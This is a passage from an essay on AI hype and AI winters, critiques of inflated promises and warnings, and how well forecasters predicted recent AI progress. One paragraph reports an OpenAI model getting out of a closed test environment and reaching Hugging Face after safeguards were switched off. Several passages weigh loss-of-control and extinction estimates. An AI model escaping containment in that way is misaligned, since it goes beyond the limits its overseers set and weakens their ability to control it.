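Money returned to AI in the 1980s because of expert systems, which applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules collected from specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one to check customers' orders and reportedly saved tens of millions of dollars a year. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason and hold conversations. DARPA responded in 1983 with Strategic Computing, promising a self-driving vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. The program eventually cost about $1 billion.

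At the main American AI conference in 1984, Drew McDermott chaired a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI". He described a future in which the big projects failed, start-ups went bankrupt and researchers hurriedly renamed their work. Some people were already calling this possibility an AI winter, by analogy with nuclear winter.

Much of it happened. Expert systems were expensive to update and could make absurd mistakes outside their narrow subjects. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed, because ordinary workstations had become cheaper and just as fast. Jack Schwartz, a new head of DARPA's computing office, cut its AI spending sharply. Japan's project ended in 1992 without achieving its most ambitious goals.

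### Whether warnings of danger contributed

People warned about AI before both collapses. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that machines might pursue the goals people gave them in ways nobody wanted. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines, and worried about keeping it under control. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that computers might one day "decide to keep us as pets" and as predicting human-level intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky disputed the quotations.

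These warnings don't seem to have caused the first winter. Lighthill complained that the machines did too little, and DARPA wanted military results. Before the second winter, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility warned that Strategic Computing might lead the armed forces to trust unreliable software with decisions about nuclear war. But Schwartz cut AI funding because he thought the field's methods weren't delivering.

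Warnings about losing a race with another country did help to raise money. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing. Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, had helped to found companies that sold them, so he stood to gain if Americans listened. Spending more on AI is the natural response to the threat of falling behind, but it is less obvious how people would respond to a danger from AI itself.

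The AI winters therefore show what happens after inflated promises, but they provide little evidence about inflated warnings. The perceptron's publicity shows that people can present the same ability as a promise or a danger. In 1958 the Navy offered the prospect of a machine that reproduces itself and knows it exists as a reason for optimism, while today the same description would belong in an essay on catastrophic risk.

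### The case that the industry is exaggerating again

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that the current wave of AI hype repeats earlier ones. They think "AI" is a marketing term for a mix of technologies, and that language models string together likely words without understanding them. In their view, people who expect AI to save humanity and people who expect it to destroy humanity both overestimate its power. They advise readers to ask exactly what a system automates, how it has been tested and who benefits.

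Their best point is that "AI" covers products with very different records, so buyers can learn little about one product from another's success. But knowing whether a model understands words as humans do isn't enough to determine what it can do. For example, a program that finds a flaw in a web browser is useful to an attacker even if it lacks that understanding.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Ball (2026) accepts, as Seymour does, that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but complains that talk of rogue machines hides who is responsible. When an OpenAI model got out of a closed test environment and reached the data platform Hugging Face, many reports said it had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a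 route to the internet. This is a serious criticism of OpenAI, but a safety campaigner could use the same facts, since engineers will presumably make mistakes with more capable models too.

Ball says Hubinger's estimate of the risk seems "plucked out of thin air". Narayanan and Kapoor argued more fully in a 2024 essay (listed in *At a glance*, an index of their work) that probabilities of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. A forecaster of AI extinction has neither a record of similar events nor a well-tested theory, so any estimate, whether very low or high, is mostly a personal judgment.

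#### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor criticised useless and harmful AI products in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is about AI's long-term effects. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools, and rejects the view that AI is something like a separate species.

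*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes how AI spreads in four stages. Researchers improve a model, companies turn it into products, early users try them, and organisations then rearrange their work around them. The last stage takes decades. When factories adopted electricity, for example, owners gained little from just replacing their steam engines, and they took about 40 years to learn to redesign the whole factory. Narayanan adds that AI agents became much more capable over roughly two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

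Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. "We're not AI skeptics," one of them said when he gave it as a speech at a conference in July. They criticise AI executives for ignoring the institutions that slow change down. They are surprised that some of the industry's strongest critics also ignore these institutions when they treat slower progress in AI as the main way to stay safe. Vinsel made a similar complaint about criti-hype, but he thought the claims about the technology itself were inflated, whereas Kapoor and colleagues mostly think people exaggerate how directly it will change the world.

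Opponents have attacked the framework from both sides. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that some of its predictions have failed or soon will. Watters (2026), a critic of AI, objects to the word "normal" in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

At least one of Narayanan's judgments now looks wrong. He said in July that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the eureka moments of great scientists. In September OpenAI published an AI's computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. He expected AI to do best in fields where others can check the answer, as they can in mathematics, but he still seems to have underestimated how soon it would produce original mathematics.

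### What the forecasts got wrong

If the companies had been inflating AI's abilities, the technology should have fallen short of expectations. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found roughly the opposite. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a good rule would have been to assume that whatever they expected in six months would take six to 18.

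| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
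| AI researchers in late 2024: when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd argued in a March 2025 article that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he has a reputation at stake. But he reports his own errors, including his estimate of a 7% chance that AI would solve such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027. He also correctly forecast little effect on GDP or employment by now.

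The misses are not independent, because AI began improving faster in 2024 and many forecasters expected at least a partial return to the earlier trend. That one mistaken assumption could make their forecasts too low on mathematics, programming and revenue all at once. Forecasts over a shorter period did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest miss it identified was on Cybench, a test of hacking, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. That doesn't support the idea that people overestimated AI's ability to hack.

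Famous predictions have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a small website that grades the most prominent public claims, had settled five by September and marked only one as correct, a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four that failed were Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Hinton's that radiologists would soon be obsolete. Five claims chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but they suggest that critics are right to distrust executives' dates, even though general expectations of AI were too low.

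Hinton's mistake is the most useful for judging warnings. AI did become good at reading scans, but Narayanan points out that radiologists adopted it and their numbers grew. Hinton was wrong mainly about what would happen once AI was good at the task. A forecast of catastrophe also depends on what happens after AI becomes capable, and test scores are weak evidence about that.

#### What this means for forecasts of catastrophe

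Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI able to overpower humanity will exist within ten years. If it does, they think there is a 40% chance that people will lose control of it, and if that happens, a 50% chance that everyone will die. Multiplying the three gives a 10% chance of extinction. After reading Todd's findings, this person might reasonably raise the first figure to 80%, which would bring the total to 16%. Even if they were certain that such AI would exist within ten years, the total would be only 20%. A sceptic who puts the chance of losing control at 1% would still get a total below 1%.

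The results also make the surveys of AI researchers harder to interpret. In the same survey where researchers expected AI to need about 30 years to solve a major mathematical problem, over half put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. If they were mainly wrong about speed, correcting that would probably make them more worried. But the error could also mean that AI researchers aren't very good at predicting AI, in which case their estimates of extinction deserve less weight.

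Narayanan and Kapoor argue against planning around superintelligence now. They compare the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been "futile to try to predict electricity or computers", as quoted in a review in Jotwell, an online law journal. They expect to have time to prepare later because they reject the idea of a sudden leap in AI's power.

That confidence depends partly on whether the obstacles that slow AI's benefits also slow its harms. A new drug needs clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years, however quickly a computer designs it, but a criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's network doesn't need anyone's approval. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for making society more resilient to such attacks instead of restricting what companies can release. They acknowledge that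 governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.
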